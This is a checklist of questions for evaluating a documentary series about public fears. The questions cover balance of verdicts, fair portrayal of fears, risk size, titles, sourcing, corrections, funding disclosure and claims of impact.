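- Do the verdicts vary? If every fear turns out to be exaggerated, or every fear turns out to be justified, the makers may have picked the fears to suit their conclusion.
- Would people who hold the fear accept the way the episode describes it?
- Could a viewer say afterward roughly how large the risk is and who faces it, or that nobody knows?
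- Does the title give the same impression as the script? Many people will see only the title.
- Are the main figures dated, and can a viewer trace them to their source?
- Have the makers publicly corrected a mistake or changed a verdict when the evidence changed?
- Do the makers disclose who paid for the series and how they chose its subjects?
- If the makers claim that the series worked, whom did they compare its viewers with? The number of views, or the share of viewers who say they learned something, can't answer this.
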